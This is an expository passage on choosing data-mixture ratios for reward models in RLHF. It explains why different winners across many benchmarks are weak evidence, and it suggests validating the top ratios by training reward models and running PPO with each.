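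Specialised benchmarks are also growing in number. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) mentions tests for several languages, for images and for agents that act in physical or simulated environments. With more benchmarks, it is easier to find one on which a given ratio wins. If seven ratios were equally good and the errors on two benchmarks were independent, the same ratio would win on both only one time in seven. Different winners are therefore weak evidence that different data work better on each benchmark, unless the leads are larger than the noise.

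For PPO, Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. A developer choosing a mixture ratio can likewise take the two or three best ratios and train a new reward model at each, starting from the language model they want to improve and using prompts like the ones they will use in PPO. They can then run PPO with each reward model and compare the resulting language models.
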